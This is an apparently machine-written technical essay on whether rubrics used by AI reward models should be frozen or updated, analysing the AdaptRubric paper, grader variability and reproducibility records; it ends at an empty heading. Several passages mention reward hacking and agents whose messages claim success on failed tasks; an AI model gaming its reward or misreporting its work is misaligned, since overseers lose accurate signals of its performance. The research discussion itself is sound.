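# Freezing or Updating the Rubrics Used by AI Reward Models

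## How rubrics produce rewards, and what can change around them

A reward model scores an AI model's work. Engineers use the score to train that model, to pick the best of several answers, or to compare two models on a task. In a rubric-based reward model, a language model produces the score by applying a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, usually with weights. Someone wrote the rubric at a particular time, for the software in use then and with certain mistakes in mind. Whoever maintains it can later keep it as it is or update it. If the rubric stays the same, scores from March and October can be comparable, and other people can repeat the result. But if the software or the trained model has changed in the meantime, the same rubric may reward the wrong thing.

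### From a list of criteria to a number

A reward model need not contain a list of criteria. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that came into use around 2022, in which people compare two answers to the same prompt and a model learns to score the preferred answer higher. The output is often a single number, which doesn't show, for example, that a medical answer lost points for leaving out a drug interaction.

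With a rubric the steps are open to inspection. There is a task, and the model under training or test, which the literature calls the policy, attempts it. The attempt may be a written answer. For an agent that clicks and types its way through software it is a trajectory, the record of the agent's actions and of what it saw after each one. A grader, usually another language model (papers also call it a judge or verifier), takes the attempt and one criterion and marks the criterion as met or not met. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, then compute the reward as the weighted share of criteria met:

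R = (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₖmₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each w is the weight of a criterion, and each m is 1 if the attempt meets that criterion and 0 if it does not. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1 regardless of how many criteria a prompt has. If there is only one criterion and a program can check it, the formula reduces to the pass-or-fail reward commonly used in mathematics and coding.

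A constructed example makes the arithmetic concrete. An agent must delete one event, a dentist's appointment, from a user's calendar.

| Criterion | Weight | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The appointment no longer appears in the calendar | 4 | met |
| Every other event is as it was | 3 | met |
| The agent checked the event's date before deleting it | 2 | met |
| The agent's closing message names the event it deleted | 1 | not met |

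The attempt earns 9 points out of 10, a reward of 0.9. Now suppose the maintainer learns that deleted events sometimes come back when the phone synchronises with the server, and adds a criterion of weight 5 that requires deletions to survive synchronisation. The same attempt fails this criterion, so it now earns 9 points out of 15, a reward of 0.6.

The ranking can also change. Another attempt that skipped the date check but met every other criterion, including the new one, scores 0.8 on the old list and 13/15, about 0.87, on the new list, so the two attempts swap ranks.

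Papers differ over how to treat mistakes. Gunjal and colleagues give points for avoiding a pitfall. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give undesirable properties a negative weight and add the size of that weight to the score when the property is absent, which produces the same total. Oddly, both versions give 0.3 to an agent that opens the calendar and does nothing, because it has left every other event as it was. *V-Rubrics* (2026), on training models to answer faithfully about images, is stricter. It gives credit only for positive criteria, and one confirmed pitfall cancels that credit. If deleting the wrong event counted as such a pitfall, an agent that deleted somebody's birthday along with the dentist's appointment would get nothing, while the plain formula could give it 0.7.

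Some marks can come from a program instead of a language model. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a program to check criteria with a known, extractable target and leaves criteria that require an understanding of language to the grader. In the calendar task, a program could compare the list of events before and after. Some systems don't add up marks at all. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10, which worked better overall than the weighted sum. But the sum is more practical when only the weights change, because a maintainer can recompute every old score from stored marks instead of running the grader again, as a single overall rating would require.

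In this literature, a "fixed" rubric can mean one shared across all prompts or one that doesn't change over time. Gunjal and colleagues found that one generic list for all prompts trained a weaker policy than lists written for each prompt, because the generic criteria missed what a particular prompt required. This finding is about sharing criteria across prompts, and rubrics written for each prompt can also stay frozen over time.

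Rubrics come from educational assessment (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*). In early language-model projects such as Sparrow and Constitutional AI, written rules helped produce training data for reward models. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI instead had a language model judge short propositions, such as whether a refusal contains an apology, and used a weighted sum of those judgements directly in the reward. The following year, Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI applied rubric rewards to medicine and science.

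### Editing the rubric or retraining the grader

How fast a maintainer can respond to a change depends on how the grader receives its criteria. A prompted grader receives them as text each time it scores, so an edit takes effect with the next score. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a similar difference in safety classification. The safeguard models take a written policy along with the content to classify, so developers can revise the policy at any time. A conventional classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples and is not given the policy behind the labels, so changing the policy requires retraining. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still perform better, so choosing a prompted grader for its easy updates may mean losing some accuracy.

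In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) make a similar criticism of reward models trained on a fixed set of human preferences. A customer service chatbot should perhaps be brief and a research assistant thorough. A reward model with one set of preferences built in can't tell the two jobs apart, and adapting it typically requires collecting new comparisons and retraining. Their alternative is a reward model that is given a principle in plain language when it scores responses.

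*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hybrid approach. A small language model, which is left unchanged, reads the prompt, the answer and one criterion, and a light classifier (a "probe") is trained on the model's internal activations to predict the mark that GPT-4o would give. A maintainer can still reword the criterion, but the probe's training labels determine what it counts as "met". On medical criteria, a probe trained on science labels agreed with GPT-4o at a macro-F1 of 0.718 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.782 for a probe trained on medical labels. On science criteria, the medical probe scored 0.702 and the science probe 0.754.

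Those losses are modest, and retraining is cheap in this case. The probe that supplied rewards in the training runs needed 500 labelled answers, at a cost of about $2.43. It is probably harder to notice that a new domain needs new labels.

### Training a policy and measuring one

Maintainers can use a rubric's scores to train a policy or to evaluate it, and much of the argument about freezing the rubric depends on which use they have in mind.

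Training uses the score to change the policy. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt, scored them, and used an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) to make the better answers in each group more likely. The update depends on how scores differ between answers to the same prompt. If all 16 calendar attempts fail the new synchronisation criterion, every score shrinks by a third but the order stays the same, so the policy learns nothing about synchronisation. In measurement, the policy doesn't change and its score is listed in a table beside other scores, where the same drop looks like a sudden loss of ability.

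A grader that marks a fixed set of answers more accurately can be worse for training, so accuracy alone is not enough to choose a training grader. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, a probe on an 8-billion-parameter model matched GPT-4o's marks on a fixed set of answers better than a probe on a 1.7-billion-parameter model did (0.864 against 0.835). Yet the policy trained on the larger probe's rewards reached a science score of only 0.506, compared with 0.643 for the policy trained on the smaller probe's rewards. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes pushed too many rewards towards the end of the scale, which left little difference within each group to learn from. They tested one family of policies in one setting, so the size of the effect may not carry over to others.

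Mahmoud and colleagues use separate graders for training and evaluation. One grader supplies the reward, and a panel of three models from different companies marks the same answers against the same criteria for evaluation only. Because the panel never influences the policy, a widening gap between the two scores is evidence of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing the work better in the intended sense. The criteria can be separated in the same way, with one rubric used to train the policy and another used only to measure it. A team that uses the same rubric for both evaluates its policy on the criteria it was trained to satisfy.

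### Repeatability, comparability and validity

Repeatability means that the same input gets the same score each time. A language-model grader's averages can be more repeatable than its scores for single items. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists, includes a test in which one grader scored three models' answers five times. No model's average moved by more than 0.0017 between runs, but only 86 to 90% of individual items got the same score every time. Averages that stable are good enough for a leaderboard, but the variation in item scores matters more in training, which attaches rewards to individual answers.

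The *ListQA* grader ran at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that adds randomness to a model's output. Setting the temperature to zero makes verdicts more consistent, but they can still change between runs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), it cut the rate at which verdicts flipped from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Stronger graders can also vary at temperature zero. In three such runs on 15 cases from Thai bar-exam essays, reported in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 was effectively deterministic, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro still varied.

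Comparability means that scores from different times or methods mean the same thing. The 0.9 and the 0.6 in the calendar example are not comparable because they are shares of different lists of criteria. This is true even though both scores lie between 0 and 1, both come from the same formula, and a perfectly repeatable grader would return each of them every time.

Validity means that the score tracks what people want from the work. A grader can be consistent and still have very little validity. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports a case in which DeepSeek-V3.2 marked 60 essays six times. Its rankings correlated with one another at about 0.85 and with the human ranking at about 0.1, where 1 is the same order and 0 is no relation. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) states that "replication sharpens a biased estimate", so repeating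 the marking does not help with this kind of error.

Freezing a rubric helps with repeatability and comparability. At best, it also preserves the rubric's initial validity, but only while the conditions around the rubric stay the same.

### Four things that move while the rubric stands still

The application that an agent operates can change while the rubrics stay fixed. *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (2026), which scores agents that operate apps and websites, keeps its rubric library fixed for reproducibility and fair comparison, but acknowledges that the library may miss new applications and workflows. If an update to the app in the calendar task moved deleted events into a bin for thirty days, the appointment would no longer appear in the calendar, so the criterion of weight 4 would be met. But the record would still exist, so a user who wanted it permanently deleted would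 not have got what they asked for.

Training also changes the policy. Early on, the calendar agent may often delete the wrong event, and the most heavily weighted criterion separates good attempts from bad ones. Once the agent always finds the right event, that criterion adds four points to every attempt and no longer distinguishes between them. A policy can also pick up habits that nobody had seen when they wrote the rubric, and Mahmoud and colleagues warn that the rubric can become easier to exploit as the policy adapts to it.

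The grader can also change while the criteria stay the same. *Judging the Judges* (2026) observes that work on rubric rewards usually treats the grader as a fixed implementation detail, but figures from Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that it deserves more attention. They gave candidate graders the same rubrics and answers and compared the marks with the majority vote of their panel. On medical prompts, agreement ranged from 61.9% for Qwen3-30B-A3B to 92.6% for GPT-5. When Qwen3-30B-A3B disagreed with the panel, it was nearly always too generous. It gave credit that the panel withheld in 37.1% of its marks and withheld credit that the panel gave in 1.0%. A team that switched from GPT-5 to Qwen3-30B-A3B would therefore see its policy's scores rise even if the policy had not improved. Some teams may have to switch graders without wanting to, because exact reproduction with a proprietary grader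 depends on access to a fixed snapshot from the provider, as Xie and colleagues point out.

Finally, people change their minds about what they want. Mu and colleagues note that labelled safety data can go out of date as guidelines evolve with models' abilities and users' behaviour. *ARCANE* (2025) addresses shifting preferences by having a manager agent draw out a stakeholder's preferences in conversation and write them down as a rubric, which then guides a worker agent without retraining. A new preference may require changing only one weight. If users of the calendar agent come to care as much about the closing message as about the deletion, the message's weight rises from 1 to 4, and the original attempt's score drops from 0.9 to 9/13, about 0.69.

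Of these four changes, only a change of grader can show up when an old trajectory is rescored under the old rubric. An app update, a stronger policy or a new preference leaves the old record and criteria unchanged, so the calendar attempt still scores 0.9 and a maintainer who checks only repeatability will see no problem.

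## Building a fixed rubric library for software agents

The calendar rubric has four criteria and covers one task. An agent that operates phones and computers receives too many different instructions for anyone to write a rubric for each by hand. A team can instead sort tasks into families, write one rubric per family in advance, and keep the rubrics in a library. In *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling*, Tao Xiong and colleagues at Zhejiang University and Xiaomi describe AdaptRubric, a reward model that uses such a library to judge whether an agent completed its task in a graphical user interface (GUI). They froze the library before testing it but let a language model add up to two criteria for each task, so only part of what the grader reads stays fixed.

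### How 232 attempts became eight rubrics

The library comes from two collections of phone tasks, each with programs that check whether the agent succeeded. *AndroidWorld* (2024) has 116 tasks in 20 apps. *MobileWorld* (2025) has 201 tasks, 117 of which require only the phone's screen. Xiong and colleagues ran one model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, on both collections and kept 116 attempts from each. According to the checking programs, 90 of the 232 attempts succeeded and 142 failed.

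Claude Opus 4.6 then compared samples of successful and failed attempts and summarised the differences. It grouped its observations into families and drafted a rubric for each. The researchers tested the drafts on held-out trajectories, asked the model to revise any rubric whose verdict contradicted the known outcome, and then left the library unchanged. The finished library is in the paper's appendix, so other teams can reuse it. But they couldn't repeat its construction exactly, because the paper doesn't report how many trajectories the researchers held out or how many rounds of revision they needed.

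The library has eight entries:

| Family | Kind of task | A mistake its rubric warns against |
|---|---|---|
| Information query | Answer a question from what is on screen | The answer comes from the model's memory, not the screen |
| Create or modify | Make or edit a note, event or file | The last screen still shows an unsaved form |
| Delete or clean up | Remove items or clear data | One item is gone when the user asked for all of them |
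| Communication | Send, reply or forward | The message is still a draft |
| Transfer | Move or copy content | Only some of the content arrived |
| State and navigation | Change a setting or open a view | The agent reached the right view and then left it |
| Composite workflow | Complete several independent goals | The agent completed the most visible goal and dropped another |
| General | Anything else | The attempt succeeded midway, but the final state is wrong |

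Each entry consists of verification steps, common pitfalls, special rules and an output format. The entries don't name any apps. For example, the rubric for creating and editing accepts any valid way of saving unless the user asked for a particular one. If an update moves the save button to another menu, this rule still works, whereas a criterion that named the old menu would need an edit. A library of general rubrics should therefore need less maintenance than one written app by app. But a general rubric leaves out details of the particular request, which AdaptRubric fills in with a separate step.

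### Scoring one attempt

Suppose a user tells the calendar agent to delete all dentist appointments in May except the one on the 20th. After the agent finishes, AdaptRubric scores the attempt in four steps.

A language model acting as a router reads the instruction and picks one of the eight families. It is prompted to go by the outcome that matters most to the user, to prefer a specific family over the general one, and to choose the composite family only when the goals are independent of each other. For example, "open the calendar and delete the event" counts as a single deletion. A lookup then retrieves the stored rubric for the chosen family, or the general rubric if no specific family fits. Xiong and colleagues don't report how often the router chooses correctly, which matters because even a good rubric is of little use for a task from another family.

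A second prompt gives the language model the instruction, the family and the most important items in the family's rubric. The model can then add up to two sentences of at most 40 words each. Every sentence must rest on an explicit phrase, value or constraint in the instruction. In this case, the model might add that the appointment on the 20th should still be there. The prompt forbids invented requirements, such as a confirmation message the user never asked for. The model can also add nothing, which would probably be right if the user had only asked to delete one dentist's appointment, since the stored rubric already includes a warning against deleting a similarly named item.

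Next, AdaptRubric selects up to ten screenshots. It keeps the first and last screens and those around important actions, such as typing text or submitting a form. Finally, the grader receives the stored rubric, any additions, the screenshots, a list of the agent's actions, the text it typed and its submitted answer. It returns a single verdict, 1 for success or 0 for failure.

The grader gives each attempt one overall verdict, without weighting criteria or marking them one by one, so a maintainer who edits a rubric has to run the grader again. The additions are looser than the other criteria, and are instance-level criteria only in a weak sense. They appear in the prompt as "focus aids". The grader should not fail an attempt just because it can't confirm one, but should treat visible evidence against one as a strong sign of failure.

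The eight rubrics and the prompts are fixed, but the choice of family and the additions depend on the instruction. Even with a frozen library, the criteria may differ each time the grader scores the same attempt, because a language model may word its additions differently or leave them out.

The adaptive part is also narrower than its name suggests. The model that writes the additions is given the user's words and the stored rubric, but has no access to the app. It can include the user's exception for 20 May, but it can't account for an update that moved deleted events into a bin. The stored deletion rubric treats a return to the list with the item gone as strong evidence of success, so the grader would probably pass an attempt that left the event in the bin. The additions would be likely to help only if the user had written "permanently".

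The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) also combines criteria derived from each request with shared ones, but uses the shared ones to assess how the agent worked. *AdaRubric* (2026), a separate project despite the similar name, derives its whole rubric from each task, and *ARCO* (2026) lets the criteria evolve with the agent during training.

### Two reward models without a library

Xiong and colleagues compare AdaptRubric mainly with ZeroGUI and OS-Themis. *ZeroGUI* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses the same prompt for every task, which is in effect a frozen, generic rubric that leaves the details to the grader. The grader has to work out what success would look like, describe each screenshot, and decide whether the final state meets the request. It sees every screenshot but none of the agent's own messages, in which the agent may claim success when the task has failed. The grader answers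 four times, and the attempt earns a reward only if all four answers are positive.

In *OS-Themis*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) have language models write the checks after the attempt is over. One model picks milestones from the trajectory and states what each should have achieved. Another compares the screens before and after each milestone. A reviewer then looks for problems that these checks missed, and a judge gives a verdict based on the whole exchange. Li and colleagues chose a strict reviewer because rewarding failures teaches the policy the wrong behaviour, which they consider worse than missing some successes.

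With Qwen3-VL-8B as the grader, AdaptRubric used about 19,000 tokens per trajectory, compared with 71,000 for ZeroGUI and 173,000 for OS-Themis. Much of ZeroGUI's token use comes from running the same query four times.

### Verdicts on 1,409 finished attempts

The main test uses OGRBench, which Li and colleagues assembled from existing benchmarks. It has 1,409 trajectories, of which 700 succeeded and 709 failed. Each reward model judged every trajectory eight times, each time with a different grader.

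The results are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of attempts labelled successful that really were) with recall (the share of real successes that the reward model labelled successful). Averaged over the eight graders, AdaptRubric scored 86.6, ZeroGUI 84.9 and OS-Themis 81.1. The 3.6-point gain in the paper's abstract is over the average of the two baselines. The gain over ZeroGUI alone is 1.7 points.

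AdaptRubric beat ZeroGUI with all eight graders, by 0.2 to 3.2 points. It lost to OS-Themis with one of them, Qwen3.6-27B, scoring 88.7 against 89.6. The choice of grader mattered more than the choice between AdaptRubric and ZeroGUI, since AdaptRubric's score ranged from 84.2 with Qwen3-VL-8B to 90.6 with Gemini 3 Flash.

The library's makers had looked only at phone tasks, so the results by platform are of particular interest:

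| Platform | Trajectories | AdaptRubric F1 | ZeroGUI F1 | OS-Themis F1 | Lead over ZeroGUI | Lead over OS-Themis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | 741 | 87.1 | 86.5 | 80.9 | 0.6 | 6.2 |
| Mobile | 188 | 87.2 | 82.6 | 85.8 | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| Windows | 213 | 80.1 | 79.5 | 75.5 | 0.6 | 4.6 |
| macOS | 77 | 88.7 | 88.6 | 71.6 | 0.1 | 17.1 |
| Web | 190 | 89.0 | 84.8 | 83.3 | 4.2 | 5.7 |

AdaptRubric got about 24 more of the 1,409 test trajectories right than ZeroGUI did. About 20 of those were on mobile and the web, which make up only 27% of the test. On the three desktop systems, the two reward models were almost equally accurate.

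These results don't show what effect building the library only from phone tasks had. AdaptRubric's lead over ZeroGUI is almost as large on the web as on mobile, although the library's makers used no web tasks. The mobile lead also depends heavily on the grader, ranging from 0.1 points with Qwen3-VL-8B to 10.8 with Gemini 3 Flash. Against OS-Themis, AdaptRubric gains least on mobile. The results are still somewhat reassuring for a maintainer, because the rubrics did no worse on average than a generic prompt on four kinds of system that their makers had not used.

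### Screenshots and criteria changed together

AdaptRubric gives the grader different criteria from ZeroGUI, but it also gives the grader different screenshots. This matters because ZeroGUI is very sensitive to them. When Xiong and colleagues increased its allowance from the last two screenshots to the last ten, its average F1 rose from 76.8 to 84.9 with the prompt unchanged. All of the improvement came from recall. That gain of 8.1 points is nearly five times the lead that AdaptRubric then had over it. (One grader, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, has identical figures in every column for two and for ten screenshots. This looks like a copying error, so the size of the gain is approximate.)

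For the main comparison, the researchers gave both reward models at most ten screenshots. ZeroGUI got the last ten, while AdaptRubric could choose from the whole attempt. OGRBench trajectories average about 20 steps, so ZeroGUI often missed the first half. The original version of ZeroGUI shows the grader every screenshot and requires a unanimous vote, whereas this test used a majority vote. A unanimous vote would probably have raised precision and lowered recall, so it's hard to tell whether the original would have scored better or worse.

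The limit of ten also seems to have lowered OS-Themis's scores. With Gemini 3 Flash, it scored 84.9 in Li and colleagues' own test and 81.5 in this one. With Qwen3-VL-235B, it scored 87.2 in their test and 86.4 in this one. The 87.2 is slightly above AdaptRubric's 86.8 with the same grader.

Three older reward models, DistRL, AndroidGen and WebRL, allow a cleaner comparison because the researchers gave them the same ten selected screenshots that AdaptRubric used. AdaptRubric averaged 86.0 across six graders, and DistRL, the best of the three, averaged 83.7. The prompts still differ in other ways, but the choice of screenshots can't explain this gap. This is the paper's best evidence that the criteria themselves improve the verdicts.

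The researchers also removed parts of AdaptRubric to see what each contributed. They did this with one grader, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B:

| Version | F1 |
|---|---|
| Stored rubrics and additions | 86.6 |
| Stored rubrics only | 84.6 |
| Additions only | 84.6 |
| Neither | 80.7 |

Xiong and colleagues call the stored rubrics and the additions complementary, but the benefits of the two also seem to overlap. Either one alone raises the score by 3.9 points, and adding the other raises it by only 2.0 more. The last row is labeled "image-only", and its description mentions only the instruction and the screenshots. If the researchers also withheld the list of actions in that version, part of the drop to 80.7 is due to missing evidence rather than missing criteria.

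With the same grader, ZeroGUI, which uses one generic prompt and four votes, scored 84.8. The frozen library alone did about as well, and only the combination of stored rubrics and instance-level additions did better. A team that freezes a library and skips those additions shouldn't expect the improvement in the paper's headline figures.

### Overlap between development and test tasks

The library's makers and its testers used some of the same tasks. AndroidWorld has 116 tasks, and the development pool has 116 AndroidWorld trajectories. The pool also has 116 trajectories from MobileWorld's screen-only set, which has 117 tasks, one of which failed to run. The pool therefore probably contains one attempt at each task that ran, which would mean that it covers all of AndroidWorld. Li and colleagues took all 188 mobile trajectories in OGRBench from AndroidWorld.

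The development and test trajectories appear to be different. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B produced the development pool, while the trajectories in OGRBench come from other agents, including smaller Qwen models and Claude Sonnet 4.5. AndroidWorld also fills in names, numbers and dates at random, so two attempts at the same task can involve different files. A rubric that says to check for an unsaved form can't contain the answer to a particular task. But the attempts in the pool determined which pitfalls went into the library, and a pitfall common in AndroidWorld is likely to recur in a test that uses AndroidWorld. The mobile result is therefore best read as performance on familiar tasks, while Ubuntu, Windows, macOS and the web test performance on unfamiliar ones.

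In the paper's main worked example, which comes from the same source, the user asks the agent to add "Hello, World!" to the top of a note in an app called Markor, and the agent puts it below the existing text. According to Xiong and colleagues, ZeroGUI and OS-Themis both passed this attempt, and AdaptRubric correctly failed it. The grader needed both the stored rubric and the additions to judge the attempt correctly. With only the stored rubric, it passed the attempt because the text was there. With only the additions, it misread the order of the lines and passed the attempt, even though the additions mentioned the top of the note.

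Li and colleagues illustrate OS-Themis with the same task and file name, and in their account it correctly marks the attempt as failed after the reviewer finds that the cursor was in the wrong place. The two papers may have used different graders, screenshots or attempts. Either way, the verdict on this note is weak evidence of how the reward models generally compare.

Another experiment also used AndroidWorld, this time to test how reward models choose between attempts. The researchers collected ten attempts at each of 113 tasks and had each reward model pick one, with Qwen3-VL-32B as the grader. When the reward models went through up to seven attempts and stopped at the first one they judged successful, AdaptRubric's choices solved 64.6% of the tasks and ZeroGUI's 62.8%, a difference of two tasks. When they compared eight attempts at once, the difference was one task. These results point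 the same way as the main test, but they come from tasks that the library's makers had almost certainly used.

### A training lead of one task

A reward model for agents is supposed to help train them, so Xiong and colleagues also tested AdaptRubric's rewards in training. They trained MAI-UI-8B, a model built to operate phones. It attempted each task four times in MobileWorld, a reward model judged the attempts, and GRPO updated the policy. The researchers repeated this procedure with different reward models, keeping everything else the same.

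The success rates are easier to judge as numbers of tasks. Tang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ClawGUI*, the source of both the training software and the untrained policy's score, evaluated on MobileWorld's 117 screen-only tasks. Xiong and colleagues don't state the size of their test, but every percentage they report matches a whole number of tasks out of 117:

| Reward model used in training | Success rate | Tasks out of 117 |
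|---|---|---|
| None | 19.70% | 23 |
| OS-Themis | 22.22% | 26 |
| ZeroGUI | 22.22% | 26 |
| DigiRL | 23.08% | 27 |
| AdaptRubric | 23.93% | 28 |

AdaptRubric leads the next best reward model by one task. The paper reports its result as 23.93 ± 0.85, and 0.85 percentage points is also one task. It doesn't explain whether this is a standard deviation or how many runs it covers, and it gives no such figure for the other reward models. If the tasks are independent and the true success rate is about 24%, chance produces a standard error of about 4.6 tasks. Even the gain over the untrained policy, at five tasks, is about that size. A task-by-task comparison could be more sensitive because all the policies faced the same test, but the paper doesn't include results for individual tasks.

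The order of the reward models is also hard to square with their accuracy. Li and colleagues work through a simplified case in which the policy can produce one good trajectory or one bad one. If p is the chance of the good one, the expected training update is proportional to

p(1 − p)(ρ − α)

Here ρ is the share of good trajectories that the reward model rewards, and α is the share of bad ones that it rewards. When the two shares are equal, the reward carries no information and the policy learns nothing. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the grader on OGRBench, ρ − α is about 0.68 for AdaptRubric, 0.67 for ZeroGUI and 0.57 for both DigiRL and OS-Themis. ZeroGUI should therefore have trained a clearly better policy than DigiRL, but DigiRL's policy solved one more task. The differences are too small for the experiment to support or contradict the formula.

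The development pool overlaps with the test here too, since it included 116 of the 117 MobileWorld tasks, and the researchers don't specify which tasks the policy practised on. They say AdaptRubric used Qwen3-VL-8B as its grader during training, but they don't name the grader for the other reward models. The result is compatible with AdaptRubric being a better training reward, but a team choosing between AdaptRubric and DigiRL would have little reason to rely on this result.

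### Why the researchers froze the library

Xiong and colleagues say they froze the library for reproducibility and fair comparison, which are good reasons in a research paper. If they had kept revising the rubrics whenever a verdict on OGRBench was wrong, AdaptRubric would have been learning from the test while ZeroGUI and OS-Themis stayed the same. But these reasons concern how to run an experiment, and they don't settle whether someone who operates a reward model for a year should keep its rubrics frozen throughout.

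The researchers concede that a fixed library may miss new apps and workflows. They add that their tests cover phones, desktops and the web, but not every possible app, interface design or way of phrasing an instruction.

They did not measure the effect of this limitation. No experiment in the paper or its appendices compares the frozen library with an updated one. The ablation removes all the stored rubrics, so it shows what they contribute to the verdicts but not whether a revised set would contribute more.

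The mobile tests couldn't have shown whether a fixed rubric library goes out of date, because AndroidWorld doesn't change over time. It installs a fixed version of each open-source app and sets the phone's clock to 15 October 2023 at the start of every task. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out that AndroidWorld varies the names, numbers and dates in an instruction but doesn't systematically vary how the interface looks or what data is already in the app.

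*Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) provides a benchmark that could support a better test. It has 100 task templates, 48 of which keep the intent of an AndroidWorld task. It extends the templates from 11 original apps to 41 new ones, and each app has a program that checks whether the agent succeeded. A team could score attempts in the new apps with AdaptRubric's current library, revise the library on some of those apps, and rescore the attempts in the remaining apps. Comparing both sets of scores with the programs' results would show how many of the frozen library's mistakes the revision corrected and how many new ones it introduced.

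## Recording everything that must stay fixed

Even with a frozen library, AdaptRubric's grader could read different criteria on two passes over the same attempt. Other parts of a reward model can also change while the rubric's wording stays the same. For example, the calendar attempt that met every criterion except the one about the closing message gets 0.9 under the weighted share. If a colleague rewrites the scoring code so that only a perfect attempt earns a reward, that attempt gets 0, even though the rubric and the grader's marks are the same.

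A maintainer who wants to be able to repeat a reward has to record everything that affects it:

| What to record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Rubric text and weights, with a version number | Someone edits a criterion, and old and new scores rest on different lists |
| Grader: exact model version, provider and date of each run | The provider puts a new model behind the same name |
| Full prompt, including rules for reading a criterion | A new prompt makes the grader stricter, or reverses the meaning of a mark |
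| Sampling settings: temperature, reasoning effort, random seeds, number of votes | A provider changes a default, and the marks shift or become noisier |
| Evidence shown to the grader, and how the system selects it | The grader passes an attempt because it never saw the failure |
| Router and instance-level criteria: model, prompts and output for each task | The same task gets different criteria on the next run |
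| Rule for combining marks, including caps, rounding and missing marks | Identical marks produce different rewards |
| Calibration: fitted values and the labelled examples behind them | Scores move although the grader's marks haven't |

### Conventions that the rubric leaves out

The grading prompt can matter more than it seems to, because it may contain rules that aren't in the rubrics. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 284 software engineering tasks with expert-written rubrics. It includes one of the grading prompts, which contains several such rules. If a criterion lists examples after "such as", one of them is enough. If a criterion contains several checks, the work must pass all of them.

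The convention for negative criteria is the easiest to get wrong. The grader answers YES when the unwanted behaviour is present, and separate code turns that YES into a failure. For example, the prompt includes a criterion that a patch does not introduce "unsafe" Rust code, and YES means that the patch did introduce it. If another team reuses the rubric and the scoring code but asks its grader whether the patch meets the criterion, the grader will answer YES for the good patches and the code will penalise them.

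Chen, Mu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the combining rule separately in *Graph-Structured Rubrics*. They combined the same marks from one grader, GPT-OSS-120B, once with a flat weighted rule and once with a fixed sequence of steps that can include caps, such as a limit on the total score when an answer is unsafe. Switching from the flat rule to the sequence raised the share of answers with exactly the reference score by 0.36 to 5.79 percentage points across four datasets. Because the marks were the same, the whole difference came from the rule and the final rounding.

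Missing marks also need a rule, because some prompts let the grader answer that it can't assess a criterion. If the grader gave that answer for the date check in the calendar example, the attempt would score 7/8, or about 0.88, under a rule that drops the criterion from the total, and 0.7 under a rule that counts it as not met.

The evidence shown to the grader must also stay fixed. Giving ZeroGUI ten screenshots instead of two raised its F1 by about eight points with the prompt unchanged. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) show their grader only the problem, the rubric and the final patch. They leave out the trajectory because earlier work found that an agent's written reasoning can sway the verdict. Adding the trajectory later would change the reward model even if the rubric stayed the same.

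Not every setting has a large effect. In the same paper, the grader's marks determined which of 16 candidate patches to submit for each problem. The chosen patches solved 54.2% of the problems when GPT-5 graded with low reasoning effort and 55.0% with high effort, a difference smaller than the margin of error of over two points. The setting is still worth recording, because individual marks may have changed and recording it takes almost no work.

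### Model names that can point to a new version

Many teams call their grader by name through a provider's API. If the name is an alias with no date or version, the provider can point it to a new model, and the team's code will keep running without an error.

For *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash mark about 5,000 pairs, each made up of a piece of work and a criterion. They did this on 19 September, calling all three models by undated names. Eight days later they used the same names to test other settings, such as higher reasoning effort. They acknowledge that a model update or a change in routing could explain part of the difference between the two sets of runs, and that later requests may return different verdicts.

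Logging the name that the API reports wouldn't have identified the exact model version. OpenAI's grader was reported as "gpt-5.6-luna", which has no date in it either. A larger DeepSeek model in the same study had a more useful, dated name, "deepseek-v4-pro-0813".

The study also shows how many settings a provider may choose. The main runs set no reasoning effort, so each provider's default applied. That default was medium for the OpenAI and Google graders but undocumented for DeepSeek, because its requests went through OpenRouter, a service that passes them on to other providers. OpenAI's grader had to run at a temperature of 1.0, while the other two ran at 0. OpenRouter later sent DeepSeek requests to a different mix of providers. None of these details would appear in a log that recorded only the three model names.

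In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra and colleagues advise model builders to pin the grader's version and to compare only scores from the same grader. The identifier they give for their own grader ends in a year and month. A team that stores an open model's weights doesn't need a provider to keep that version available, but it may have to accept a weaker grader.

It also helps to save every mark, as Rao and Callison-Burch did. Saved marks preserve the old results even if a grader becomes unavailable, but they can't show how that grader would have marked a new attempt.

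### How much marks vary between identical runs

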